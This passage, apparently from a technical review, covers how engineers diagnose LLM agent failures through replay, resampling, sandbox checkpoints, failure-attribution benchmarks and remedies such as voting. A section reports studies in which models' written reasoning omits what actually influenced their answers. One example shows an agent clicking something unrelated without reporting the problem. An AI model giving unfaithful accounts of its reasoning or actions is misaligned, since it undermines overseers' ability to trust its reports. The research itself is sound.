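To resample a failed run, Luan and colleagues' system, SymTrace, restarts the agent and replays the recorded results up to the step where the failure began. Before returning each result, it checks that the agent has made the same request as in the original run. From that step on, everything runs live. This reproduced the failure in 81% of attempts, and 52% of the failures recurred in all three attempts.

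If every failure had the same 81% chance of recurring each time, 53% would recur three times in a row, almost exactly the reported figure. This suggests that few of these failures were flukes or perfectly consistent errors. For full reruns, a uniform 68% chance would give 31%, but the actual figure was 41%, so some tasks failed in the same way much more reliably than others.

The improvement from 68% to 81% is modest partly because 71% of the failures began so early that SymTrace had only two or three steps to play back. In those cases it beat a full rerun by 10 percentage points, compared with 26 points when it could play back at least nine steps. The live part of the run also depended on external services. In one case, Wikipedia responded normally to the agent's request in the original run but returned a "too many requests" error during the replay.

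A language model decided whether two failures were the same. An audit of 72 of its decisions confirmed five mistakes, all of them reproductions it had missed, so the true reproduction rates may be slightly higher.

### Resampling one step or the rest of the run

An engineer can resample a single inference step using only the exact context and the same model and settings, then discard the replies without executing any payments. If four of 200 replies to Monday's context chose S-104, the estimated error probability would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 5%.

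This doesn't show whether the agent would have noticed its mistake and recovered. To find out, the engineer has to let the run continue, with working tools and the right data for the later steps.

DBOS's *AI Agents Do Weird Things (and what to do about it)*, a blog post from a company that makes workflow software, recommends saving the result of every model and tool call. A developer can then copy a run up to the step before the failure and continue from there, which the post calls forking. This saves the time and tokens needed to repeat the earlier steps. But the post goes too far when it presents forking as a way to reproduce the misbehaviour, because the model samples new tokens after the fork. If the mistake has a 2% probability, an average of 49 in 50 forks will not repeat it.

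The post's advice on repairs has the same weakness. It suggests changing the faulty step, forking the run, and checking whether the problem has gone. If the error occurs 2% of the time, that check would pass 98% of the time even if the change did nothing.

### How checkpointing restores files and programs

Saved tool results are enough to continue an agent whose tools only return information. An agent that edits files or runs programs also changes its environment, and its next step depends on those changes. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the environment's state.

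Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, describe a system that saves an agent's sandbox, the isolated environment where it runs commands. To make a checkpoint, it does the following:

1. Wait until the agent has finished an action, so that no file is half-written.
2. Freeze the current files and put an empty layer on top of them. Later changes go into the new layer and leave the frozen files intact.
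3. Make a frozen copy of the running program. The copy shares memory with the original until one of them changes something, so this takes little time. A second copy goes to disk in the background.
4. Register the files and the program together as one checkpoint.

To return to an earlier state, the system switches to the old file layers and then starts a program from the frozen copy. It has to restore both, because if only the files went back, the program's memory would still hold file contents that no longer exist on disk.

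In its developers' own tests, DeltaBox took about 11 milliseconds to save a checkpoint, which it did while the agent was waiting for the model, and about 2 milliseconds to restore one. Two existing sandboxes, E2B and CubeSandbox, took about a second to save a state in the same tests and about half a second to restore one. DeltaBox is faster because it saves only changes. In the coding tasks that Dong and colleagues examined, an average step changed 12% of the program's memory and 0.005% of the files.

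Restoring a sandbox doesn't undo changes to remote services. If an agent updates a remote customer database and writes a local report about the update, restoring the sandbox removes only the report. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) handles this with compensating actions, which undo earlier operations. For example, the system saves a database row's old values before the agent changes them, so that it can write them back. In tests on system and database administration, compensating actions and local checkpoints together added 1% to 3% to task time.

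Planarian is mainly designed to help an agent recover, so after restoring an earlier state, it also adds a description of that state and of previous attempts to the agent's context. The description is meant to keep the agent from repeating a mistake, but an engineer who wants to know how likely the mistake was has to leave it out, because it changes the context they are trying to test.

### Is the restored state really the same?

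A restored state can look identical to the original and still behave differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), using a simulated environment whose tools failed at random 5% or 20% of the time. They replaced the model with a fixed rule for choosing actions, so any difference had to come from the environment. They saved 24 states at each failure rate, restored each one, and compared what followed with the original run.

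The copies of each state agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases at the lower failure rate and 20 at the higher one. The saved state didn't include the position in the sequence of pseudo-random numbers that determined which tool calls failed, so every copy started from the same wrong position. Saving and restoring that position as well made all the copies match the original.

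An engineer should therefore compare a restored run with the original, not just with other restored runs. The final score was the same in every case, so comparing scores would have missed the problem. The experiment doesn't show how much such differences would affect a real model's choices.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found a related problem in AppWorld's simulated apps. They reran the agent's recorded code from 71 failed runs by a 2024 version of GPT-4o, without calling the model. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the original in their printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before each step, 68 matched.

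Most of the extra matches were runs whose only visible difference had been the text of login tokens. That difference is harmless when a person compares the two logs, but it matters more when a live model will read the text, since any change to the context can change the model's next choice. In four other cases, the printed output and test results had matched but the database contents differed.

Even runs that passed all the checks could behave differently later. In one pair of matching replays, the agent had logged in to an app 20 times. One replay produced 20 different tokens and the other produced the same token every time, but this difference did not appear in the printed output or the database. Liu and Lu then logged out with the latest token and tried to create a playlist with the first one. This worked in the first replay but failed in the second, because logging out had cancelled the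 only token.

### When the original state is out of reach

Some actions can't be fully undone. The firm may recover 48,200 euros from Anderson Freight, but the bank records will then show two transfers, and nobody can unsend an email. An engineer who wants to continue such a run has to replace the live service with recorded results or a test copy. Recorded results work only until the agent makes a call that it didn't make the first time.

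Outside data may also have changed since the failure. If the trace contains the original tool results, the engineer can still rebuild the context of the failed step, but any tool call after that step will return current data.

The model may also become unavailable. Once a provider retires a version, its customers can still replay its recorded outputs, but they can no longer resample it to measure how often it makes a mistake. Resampling its successor would only measure the successor's error rate. A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same, so it makes sense to resample soon after a failure. A firm that runs an open model can keep the old version and use deterministic inference to repeat a particular draw exactly.

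Privacy rules may keep engineers from reading the trace, as they did when Anthropic investigated its server faults. Removing personal data is a common compromise, and Chawla and Koul's system removes secrets before storing anything. But this can remove the cause of the failure. If the software replaces both "Anderson" and "Andersen" with "[COMPANY]", nobody can test whether the model confused them. Replacing them with equally similar invented names, such as "Petersen" and "Peterson", would protect the companies and might preserve the error, but the error rate could still differ in the new context.

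### Does written reasoning show what caused an error?

A trace may include the reasoning that the model wrote before it chose a supplier, but this text may leave out what actually influenced the choice. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

A common test adds a misleading hint to a question and checks whether the model mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analyses 12 open reasoning models that answered 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hints, such as a user's opinion or a pattern in the answers. In 55% of the 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, its private reasoning and visible answer diverged. The rate ranged from 20% for Qwen3.5-27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash.

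A model could have chosen some of those wrong answers without the hint. Still, the large gap between models means an engineer can't assume the visible explanation matches the private reasoning. The private reasoning may be incomplete too. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by a different group led by Chen, which found that reasoning models mentioned relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

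Other tests change the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several of them:

- Ask for the answer without any reasoning. If it stays the same, the reasoning may have been unnecessary.
- Put a mistake into the reasoning. If the answer doesn't change, the model may not have relied on that part.
- Replace the reasoning with meaningless tokens and see whether the answer survives.

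These experiments mostly used test questions, so their percentages don't apply to agents that pay invoices. But they do show that a model can give a plausible explanation for a choice that had another cause. The invoice agent might write that it chose S-104 because the name matched, when it would have chosen whichever record came first.

The agent's own explanation afterwards is even weaker evidence. If the engineer types "Why did you pay Anderson Freight?", the model generates a new answer from the history it receives. It has no access to the earlier calculation, so unless that history includes its original reasoning, it has little more information than the engineer does.

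Customers of hosted models may have only a summary of the model's reasoning, as with OpenAI's reasoning models. If the provider also keeps that hidden reasoning in the context between steps, the customer's trace doesn't contain the full context.

### Why the reasoning is still worth reading

Written reasoning can affect what the model does next, because each token becomes part of the context for later ones. If the model writes "the total is 48.2 million euros" and then pays 48,200,000, the earlier sentence very probably contributed to the payment. The mistake is also visible in the text, so an engineer can check the figure against the invoice without knowing why the model wrote it. Huo and colleagues argue that many agent failures are visible only in the recorded sequence of reasoning, actions and results.

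Some evidence suggests that newer kinds of model explain themselves better. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without separate reasoning, although the comparison used only one kind of hint. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, the difficulty of the task also matters. This is plausible, since a model may have to write down a long calculation to get it right but can choose between two suppliers without writing anything.

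The reasoning is most useful as a source of hypotheses that the engineer can test by resampling. Suppose the trace contains the sentence "The first result matches the invoice." The engineer can swap the two supplier records and run the step another 200 times. If the agent now pays Andersen Freight almost every time, the order of the records mattered. If the error rate stays the same, the sentence probably didn't describe the real cause.

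### Looking inside the model

Resampling shows how often the model makes a choice and which changes to the context affect it, but not what happens inside the model. With an open model, an engineer can copy internal values from a correct run into a failed one, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did to find out how models link names to facts. If copying the values at the supplier's name changes the payment from S-104 to S-117, those values carry information the model used to make its choice.

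This kind of evidence doesn't depend on what the model wrote about itself, but gathering it takes specialist work and access that customers of hosted models don't have. It also shows where the relevant information was more readily than why that information was wrong. Customers could run the same context through an open model, but the result would apply to that model, not the one that paid Anderson Freight.

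## How can the step that caused a failure be found?

A failure often becomes visible at a later step than the one that made it likely. Suppose an agent processing a difficult invoice writes the wrong supplier, "Anderson Freight", in its notes at step 2, looks up that company's bank details at step 3, and pays it at step 4. The trace shows the wrong payment at step 4, but with the wrong name already in its notes, the agent would probably have paid the wrong company no matter how many times it repeated steps 3 and 4.

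Researchers call the search for the step that caused a failure failure attribution. *DeFA* (2026) gives an example from a system of several agents. One agent fetched a table of film rankings at step 12, another used it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the system reported the resulting count at step 19. The user saw only a wrong count, but the people who labelled the run placed the error at step 16.

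### Marking the first mistake

The usual method is to have a person or a model read the trace and mark the earliest mistake that led to the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this task. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, in which agents with different roles take turns acting.

Three experts marked the responsible agent and step in each run. By the benchmark's definition, a mistake is decisive if correcting that action would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the decisive one. The experts judged this by reading the logs, which took about 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per run. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

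Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the marked step. The best one examined the log one step at a time and was right 14.2% of the time on average, compared with 11.6% for random guessing. Showing the model the whole log at once worked better for naming the responsible agent and was right 53.5% of the time. All three methods almost never found the right step in the longest runs, which had about 100 steps.

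Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *DoVer* that even strong models with long contexts struggle to debug traces, based on the results of TRAIL, the 2025 benchmark that labels errors in traces by type. But they found that some of the low scores on Who&When were due to the labels. They reviewed 29 of its runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the system had tried several strategies, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents shared the blame. For example, one agent told another to click a button that didn't exist, and the other clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, Ma and colleagues saw no clear error at the marked step.

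GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. The samples are small, but a gap that large suggests the benchmark partly measures whether a model resolves ambiguous cases the same way as the three people who labeled them.

More recent systems break the job into smaller tasks. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentScope, which converts the trace into a graph that records each step's purpose, action and result. A model then checks the graph for ten kinds of failure, such as an action that contradicts the reasoning before it, and chooses the failure that best explains the outcome. AgentRx (Huo and colleagues) has a model write rules that a correct run should satisfy, then checks every step against them.

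Bi and colleagues tested AgentScope on Who&When and on AgentErrata, a set of 303 runs that they built. This table shows how often AgentScope named exactly the right step without seeing the correct answer to the task. The figure in brackets is the score of the better of two simpler methods from Zhang and colleagues, using the same model.

| Model | AgentErrata | Who&When, automatically generated systems | Who&When, hand-built system |
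|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% (9%) | 29% (17%) | 22% (17%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 31% (3%) | 25% (25%) | 22% (24%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35% (18%) | 37% (34%) | 26% (16%) |

AgentScope's large gains are on AgentErrata. The researchers made AgentErrata by inserting an error into each successful run that caused the task to fail, so they knew where the error was. But the inserted errors belong to the same ten kinds that AgentScope checks for, which gives it an advantage. On the natural failures in Who&When, AgentScope with GPT-5.1 did not improve on the simpler methods. Bi and colleagues found that it often chose a step later than the marked one in the same chain of events, because it looks for the error that best explains the outcome, whereas Who&When generally marks the first mistake.

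*FALAT* (2026) traces how steps depend on each other before choosing one as the cause of the failure, and reports higher accuracy than earlier methods. It also counts an answer as correct if the answer matches the Who&When label. This score can't show whether the labels are right, because nobody reran the agent to check them.

### Measuring where the chance of success falls

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) use an experiment instead of a reader's judgement to find the step that caused a failure. They restart the agent many times from points along a failed run and count how often it succeeds.

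The prefix value *V*(*hₜ*) is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from *hₜ*, the history of the run up to and including step *t*, with the steps it has left. Before the first step, *V*(*h*₀) is simply the agent's success rate on the task. At the end of a failed run, *V* is 0. The drop at step *t* is

*Δₜ* = *V*(*hₜ*₋₁) − *V*(*hₜ*)

and the step's responsibility share is the drop divided by the initial success rate:

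*ρₜ* = *Δₜ* / *V*(*h*₀)

Suppose the invoice agent has a 60% success rate on the difficult invoice, and its prefix values on the failed run are as follows.

| Step | What the agent did | *V* before | *V* after | Drop | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read only the first page | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 8% |
| 2 | Wrote "Anderson Freight" in its notes | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 75% |
| 3 | Looked up Anderson's bank details | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
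| 4 | Paid Anderson | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 17% |

The note at step 2 accounts for three-quarters of the loss. The payment accounts for 17%, because until then the agent still had a one-in-ten chance of noticing its mistake. The shares of a failed run always add up to 100%, since *V* falls from its initial value to 0. A step has a negative share if the agent partly recovered there.

### Do the marked mistakes match the drops?

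Shen and colleagues used 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents try to fix real bugs in open-source Python projects and automatic tests check the fixes. Their main agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, with a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 100 steps. It attempted each task eight times. The researchers then studied 47 failed runs on tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of the eight attempts.

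To restart a run partway through, the researchers executed its recorded commands again in a fresh sandbox and checked that the outputs and files matched the original. They tested about every fifth step in the first 50 and every tenth after that, letting the agent continue eight times from each. Where the success rate fell sharply between two tested steps, they tested the steps in between and added more continuations. The procedure took an average of 331 continuations per failed run.

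Separately, four OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3) each judged all 47 traces, marking the first mistake or answering that there was none. Of the 188 answers, 162 named a step. Shen and colleagues measured *V* just before and just after each of these steps, usually with at least 16 continuations on each side.

At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's measured chance of success did not drop. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the decisive step, which the researchers define as the one with the largest drop. Another 43 named a step after the point of no return, where the researchers could already be confident that the agent's chance of success was below 15%.

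In one run, the agent had to fix a bug in the spacing of subfigures in Matplotlib, a plotting library. Nine of 32 continuations from the end of step 5 succeeded. At step 6, the agent decided that the fault must be in a different part of the code and searched for that part. None of the 32 continuations from the end of that step succeeded. The search command was harmless, but by then the agent had committed to the wrong diagnosis. Three judges marked step 17, where the agent first stated that diagnosis in full, and the fourth marked step 49, a passing test.

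In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came no later than the agent's first change to the code. Edits made up 31% of the steps that judges marked but only 6% of the decisive steps. A wrong edit is easy to see in a trace, but a decision to look in the wrong file can seem reasonable when the agent makes it.

Shen and colleagues also gave the judges ten successful runs without telling them the outcome. The instructions defined an error as a mistake that contributes to a wrong outcome, so the right answer for each of these runs was "no mistake". GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each marked a mistake in eight of them, GPT-5.5 in four, and o3 in three. Some of these may have been real mistakes that the agent recovered from.

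A human annotator with a software engineering background marked 30 of the failed runs and the same ten successful ones. The annotator was much more careful with the successful runs, marking a mistake in only one. In the failed runs, the annotator named 23 steps, of which 2 matched the decisive step and 10 came after the point of no return. The researchers measured *V* before and after ten of the named steps and found that it didn't drop at five. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the same procedure and marked no mistakes in the successful runs, but *V* didn't drop at 9 of the 12 steps it named that the researchers could check. So a reader who recognises successful runs well can still be poor at finding where a failed run went wrong.

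The results were similar for a second, weaker agent, which ran on Qwen3.5-9B. Across 60 failed runs, 63% of the marked steps showed no drop, and 14 of 240 answers named the decisive step.

### What would a restart gain?

Prefix values that show where a run went wrong should also show when to abandon it and start again. Shen and colleagues calculated the first step at which a fresh attempt, limited to the remaining steps, had a success rate at least ten percentage points higher than continuing. Restarting there would raise the expected success rate on these tasks from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the step a judge labeled as the error would lower it to between 0.36 and 0.41.

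This comparison favours the measured restart point because it assumes that restarts based on prefix values never interrupt a run that would have succeeded, while the judges' restarts interrupt a successful run whenever the judges wrongly mark a mistake in it. On the failed runs alone, restarting at the labels from either GPT-6 model gave an expected success rate of 0.32, slightly higher than the 0.29 at the measured point. The measured point's advantage over those labels therefore depends on not interrupting successful runs. The study didn't test whether prefix values can avoid such interruptions, because it measured them only on failed runs.

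The researchers also made 240 real restarts, eight for each of the 30 failed runs that had a measured restart point. These succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. In 13 of the 30 runs, the restart point was before the first step, where restarting and continuing are the same thing, so any apparent advantage there was chance. The published results for individual runs show that restarts succeeded 26% of the time in those 13 runs, compared with an estimated 27% for continuing, and 49% of the time in the other 17, compared with an estimated 25%.

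Abandoning a failing run early can help a lot, but measuring the whole curve isn't a practical way to decide when to do it. An engineer who can run hundreds of continuations and test them automatically for success could just keep the first one that passes.

### What prefix values can miss

Prefix values can locate an error only if the agent sometimes avoids it. If the invoice agent chooses S-104 every time, *V* is 0 from the start and never drops. Choosing S-104 is still the decisive error under the Who&When definition, because replacing it with S-117 would make the run succeed. The definitions differ because Zhang and colleagues compare the agent's action with a correct one, while Shen and colleagues compare it with what the same agent usually does at that point.

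This excludes most of the failures in the study's data. The main agent failed 380 of its first 1,200 runs. Only 84 of those failures were on tasks it solved two to six times out of eight, and 280 were on tasks it solved once or never. Prefix values are therefore useful for studying chance variation, but an engineer needs another method for consistent errors.

Even on suitable tasks, it is often uncertain which step was decisive. Only 13 of the 47 runs had at least 32 continuations on both sides of the largest drop. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure found the exact step 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. It is therefore unsurprising that the judges rarely named the same step as the procedure.

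The finding that 66% of marked steps showed no drop is stronger, because it doesn't depend on which step was decisive. But 16 continuations on each side of a step can miss a small drop. If a step lowered the chance of success from 30% to 20%, this test would show no drop about one time in three. Large drops at the marked steps were rare: only 9 of the 162 labels had a measured drop of 0.2 or more.

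Many failures also have no single decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, no step accounted for half or more of the total loss. In one run on SymPy, an algebra library, the agent's chance of success fell gradually over more than twenty steps as it pursued a wrong idea about where invalid numbers came from. Anyone asked to name the mistake in such a run has to pick one step, even though no single step was decisive.

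The step limit also makes the results harder to interpret. A continuation from step 80 has only 20 steps left, so *V* can fall because the agent is running out of steps, even if it has made no mistake. Nearly a third of the main agent's continuations ended by reaching the limit. When the researchers gave ten runs the full 100 steps from every restart, the largest drop in *V* came later in four of them.

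The method also requires rebuilding the agent's environment exactly. Shen and colleagues managed this for 70 of 94 runs, and most of the others failed because their commands printed values that changed each time. All these agents worked in sandboxes, where automatic tests decided whether they had succeeded. An invoice agent would need a test bank and a program that checks whether each payment went to the right account. The evidence so far comes from two open models from the same family, using the same harness on one benchmark.

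Cost is the most obvious obstacle. The main agent's 47 curves took 15,576 continuations, while all the judges' readings of its runs cost $53. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) tries to avoid the continuations by computing a reward for each step and choosing the step with the lowest reward. But it checks its choices against the Who&When labels, so its results don't show whether the agent's chances of success fell at those steps.

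### What a reader's label is still good for

A labeled step is a better guide than a random one. Shen and colleagues calculated how much of a run's total loss fell within one step of each label. For the two GPT-6 judges, the average was 16%, compared with 4% for a randomly chosen step. An engineer with an 80-step trace could reasonably start reading near the label, as long as they also read the steps before it.

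Labels are more reliable when combined across many failures. On the hand-built system in Who&When, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as responsible for the most failures, although they usually got the exact step wrong. Knowing which agent fails most is enough to decide which component to work on first.

A reader can also recognise a consistent error that prefix values would miss. If the name on the invoice is "Andersen" and the agent wrote "Anderson" in its notes, the note is wrong whether or not the agent makes that mistake every time. The step where an error becomes visible may also be the best place to stop it, whatever its cause, for example by checking the bank account before each payment.

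An engineer could test a label by running 16 continuations from just before the marked step and 16 from just after it, about a tenth of the number Shen and colleagues needed to measure a full curve. But most such tests will probably find no drop. In simulations, a search that began at GPT-6.1 Sol's label found a drop of at least 0.25 there in only 40 of 940 attempts, and it took almost as much computation as the full search.

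### Changing the run or building new tasks

Ma and colleagues' DoVer tests a suspected cause by editing the run and continuing from the edit. The ProbeAgent system (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead builds new tasks to see whether the same agent repeats the mistake. Both experiments provide evidence about cause that differs from that of a label or a prefix value.

| Method | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
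|---|---|---|
| Reading the trace | The agent did something that looks wrong | Whether the run would otherwise have succeeded |
| Prefix values | This agent's chances fell at this step | Whether the step was wrong, and why the chances fell |
| DoVer | A particular change can rescue the run | Whether the change removed the cause or worked around it |
| ProbeAgent | The agent makes the same error on other tasks | Whether that error caused the original failure |

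DoVer divides a run into attempts, starting a new one whenever the system makes a new plan. For each attempt, a model picks a suspect step and rewrites the plan or the instruction to an agent at that point. The system keeps everything before the edit and runs live from there. If the task then succeeds, that supports the suspicion, while a failure counts against it only if the agent followed the edit.

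The edits turned 18% of failed attempts into successes on AssistantBench, a set of web tasks, and 28% on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks. In a different agent framework, used for maths problems, they turned 49% into successes. Across the web and assistant tasks, the method confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the suspected causes and left the rest undecided.

Unlike prefix values, this method can expose a consistent error, because the edit can make the agent do something it would never have done without it. But a successful edit doesn't prove the engineer has found the cause. Adding "pay supplier S-117" to the invoice agent's instructions at any point before the payment would probably rescue the run, wherever the agent first confused the names. Ma and colleagues found that several edits could each repair the same failure, so they consider it a mistake to insist on one responsible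 step.

An edit can also seem to work by chance, so the engineer has to run the unedited version from the same point and compare the two success rates.

ProbeAgent starts with an explanation of one failure, such as "the agent computed the total but stopped before saving the report". It then builds new tasks that contain the suspected trigger but differ in subject, data or file format. For example, a spreadsheet analysis task might become a database query that also requires saving a file. The agent that failed attempts the new tasks, and a model judges whether the same error occurs.

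Huang and colleagues tested 119 explanations of errors by checking whether the errors recurred in new tasks. In 48 cases, the error never recurred. Only 20 cases met their criterion for "agent behaviour", which requires the error to recur in at least two-thirds of three or more new tasks. In another 26, the error recurred less often, and 25 had too few new tasks to judge. A convincing explanation of one trace is therefore weak evidence that the agent has a general problem.

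These categories don't separate chance variation from consistent errors, though. The agent normally attempts each new task three times, and the error counts as recurring if it appears in any attempt. With three new tasks, an error that occurs in 30% of runs would meet the criterion for agent behaviour 73% of the time. An error that occurs in 2% of runs would be absent from all nine attempts 83% of the time. Huang and colleagues would then class it as specific to the original task, even if it was equally likely on every task.

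Building valid tasks is also difficult. In 1,451 attempts, automatic checks rejected 349 candidates and a reviewing model rejected another 638, most often because an agent could pass the test without doing the intended work. An engineer who skipped this review could blame the agent for a problem in the test.

For the invoice agent, the new tasks could be invoices from other pairs of suppliers with similar names, such as Petersen and Peterson. If the agent often confused those too, the firm would know that the problem wasn't limited to one invoice and would have more cases to test a repair on. The engineer would still have to restart the agent from Monday's trace to find out whether Monday's payment went wrong at the supplier search or at the payment itself.

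## What reduces these errors, and how many runs show that a fix works?

Once the firm knows whether Monday's payment was a chance error, a consistent error or a harness fault, it can choose a remedy. A remedy that works for one may do nothing for another, and some have much better evidence than others.

| Remedy | What it can reduce | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Move fixed steps into ordinary code | Any model error in those steps | Mostly argument, plus a benchmark result with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
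| Repeat a step and vote | Chance errors | One puzzle, solved with a small model from 2025 |
| Repair the harness | Harness faults, and model errors that a check or better information can prevent | Four benchmarks and five models, all since replaced |
| Ask a person before acting | Any error the person notices | Small user studies from 2025 and 2026 |

### Moving fixed steps into code

In many agents, the model decides things that have only one right answer, such as which item on a list comes next. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that a program should control the loops, branches and order of steps, and call the model only for language or judgement. In their example, an agent has to fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. A model that runs the loop itself may fetch one page twice, skip another or start the report early. A three-line `for` loop visits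 each page exactly once and leaves only the summaries to the model. Better instructions make the model more likely to follow the right order, but they can't guarantee it.

The invoice agent has five inference steps. In a version built this way, the model would read the invoice once and return the supplier's name, the total and the unit as printed. Code would multiply 48.2 by 1,000, find the supplier registered as "Andersen Freight", pay it and mark the invoice as paid. If each inference step were right 98% of the time and all five had to be right, the original agent would handle 90% of invoices correctly and the new one 98%. Any bug in the new code would affect every similar invoice, but an engineer could reproduce it at will.

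Qi and colleagues tested an agent of this kind on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and succeeded on 86.8% of tasks within 15 steps. The same model scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. The comparison covers only three of the benchmark's domains. The researchers also didn't test their agent without the code-controlled loop, so its prompts and tools may explain some of the gain. The gate described earlier provides more direct evidence. It raised an agent's success rate from about 30% to 98% by blocking steps attempted out of turn.

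The model still has to interpret the invoice, and if it wrongly outputs "millions" as the unit, the code will multiply by a million every time. A program can also use the model's output to choose the next stage, but that output can be wrong too. Qi and colleagues accept that the model may need to stay in control of open-ended work, such as research with no known stages.

Fixed rules also fail on cases their author didn't expect. If the name on an invoice is "Andersen Freight ApS", an exact match finds no supplier. This is a much better failure than paying Anderson, because somebody will notice it. In Yuan and Ramanathan's work on dark matter papers, an agent that wrote its own conversion code did much better than a fixed pipeline. I think the case for ordinary code is very strong for arithmetic, exact matching and the order of steps, but much weaker for anything that requires reading.

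### Repeating a step and voting

For the steps that remain with the model, the harness can send the same context several times and use the most common answer. If each reply has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of five replies is wrong 0.9% of the time. But if the context makes the model give the same wrong answer 80% of the time, the majority is wrong 94% of the time.

The average error rate doesn't show which of these situations applies. Suppose one invoice in eight misleads the model 80% of the time and the others never do. The average error rate is again 10%, but taking the majority answer from five runs raises it to 11.8%.

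*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Its system, MAKER, made a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini for every vote on every move. Each call received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position.

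For each move, MAKER kept sampling until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single reply is right with probability *p*, and all wrong replies agree, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

The researchers set *k*, the required lead in votes, to 3. If one reply in a thousand is wrong, which is roughly the rate they measured for replies of normal length, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a billion moves. The chance of finishing all the moves without a mistake is then about 99.9%, compared with about 35% for a lead of two votes and practically zero for a single vote.

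MAKER solved the puzzle without an error. It also discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted instead of repairing them, because such replies were more likely to contain faulty reasoning.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every move, which was only approximately true. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. But in the full run, one move needed 18 rounds of voting. With a uniform error rate, the first two votes would both be wrong on only one or two of the million moves. Both were wrong much more often when the software allowed long replies, and especially when it repaired their format. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that one troublesome context doesn't affect every vote.

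The experiment shows that voting can almost eliminate small, mostly independent errors. It is much weaker evidence that voting would help ordinary agents, because the prompt contained the strategy and every move had one right answer. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can also solve the puzzle. They chose it to study whether models can carry out a known plan reliably.

For the invoice agent, a vote of three would reduce the chance of picking the wrong supplier from 2% to about 0.1%, at three times the cost of that step. The harness would compare only the supplier numbers and amounts, and hold the payment until the vote was over.

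### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If one model consistently misreads an invoice, asking several different models may not fix the error, because their mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when the more accurate models came from different companies.

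Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models, including recent ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

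The researchers conclude that majority voting doesn't help. That conclusion is too strong, because the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average score was 74.6%. But if the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. A firm that already knows which model is best would do better to use that model alone.

Some of the hardest questions were about a document that the models hadn't received, and voting can't supply missing information. If the harness had dropped the line saying that amounts are in thousands before any model saw the invoice, five different models would all underpay Andersen Freight.

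Different models' errors also overlap outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model. At that level, averaging the three models' forecasts reduces error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts would.

Most of these comparisons use one answer per model, so they can't show how often each model would repeat its mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) samples five answers from each model and compares all 25 pairs of answers between two models, which better measures how often the two fail together.

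A second model can still help catch errors. If its output gives a different supplier, the harness can stop the payment and send it to a person for review. Agreement between the two models is only weak evidence that the payment is right.

### Repairing the harness from failed runs

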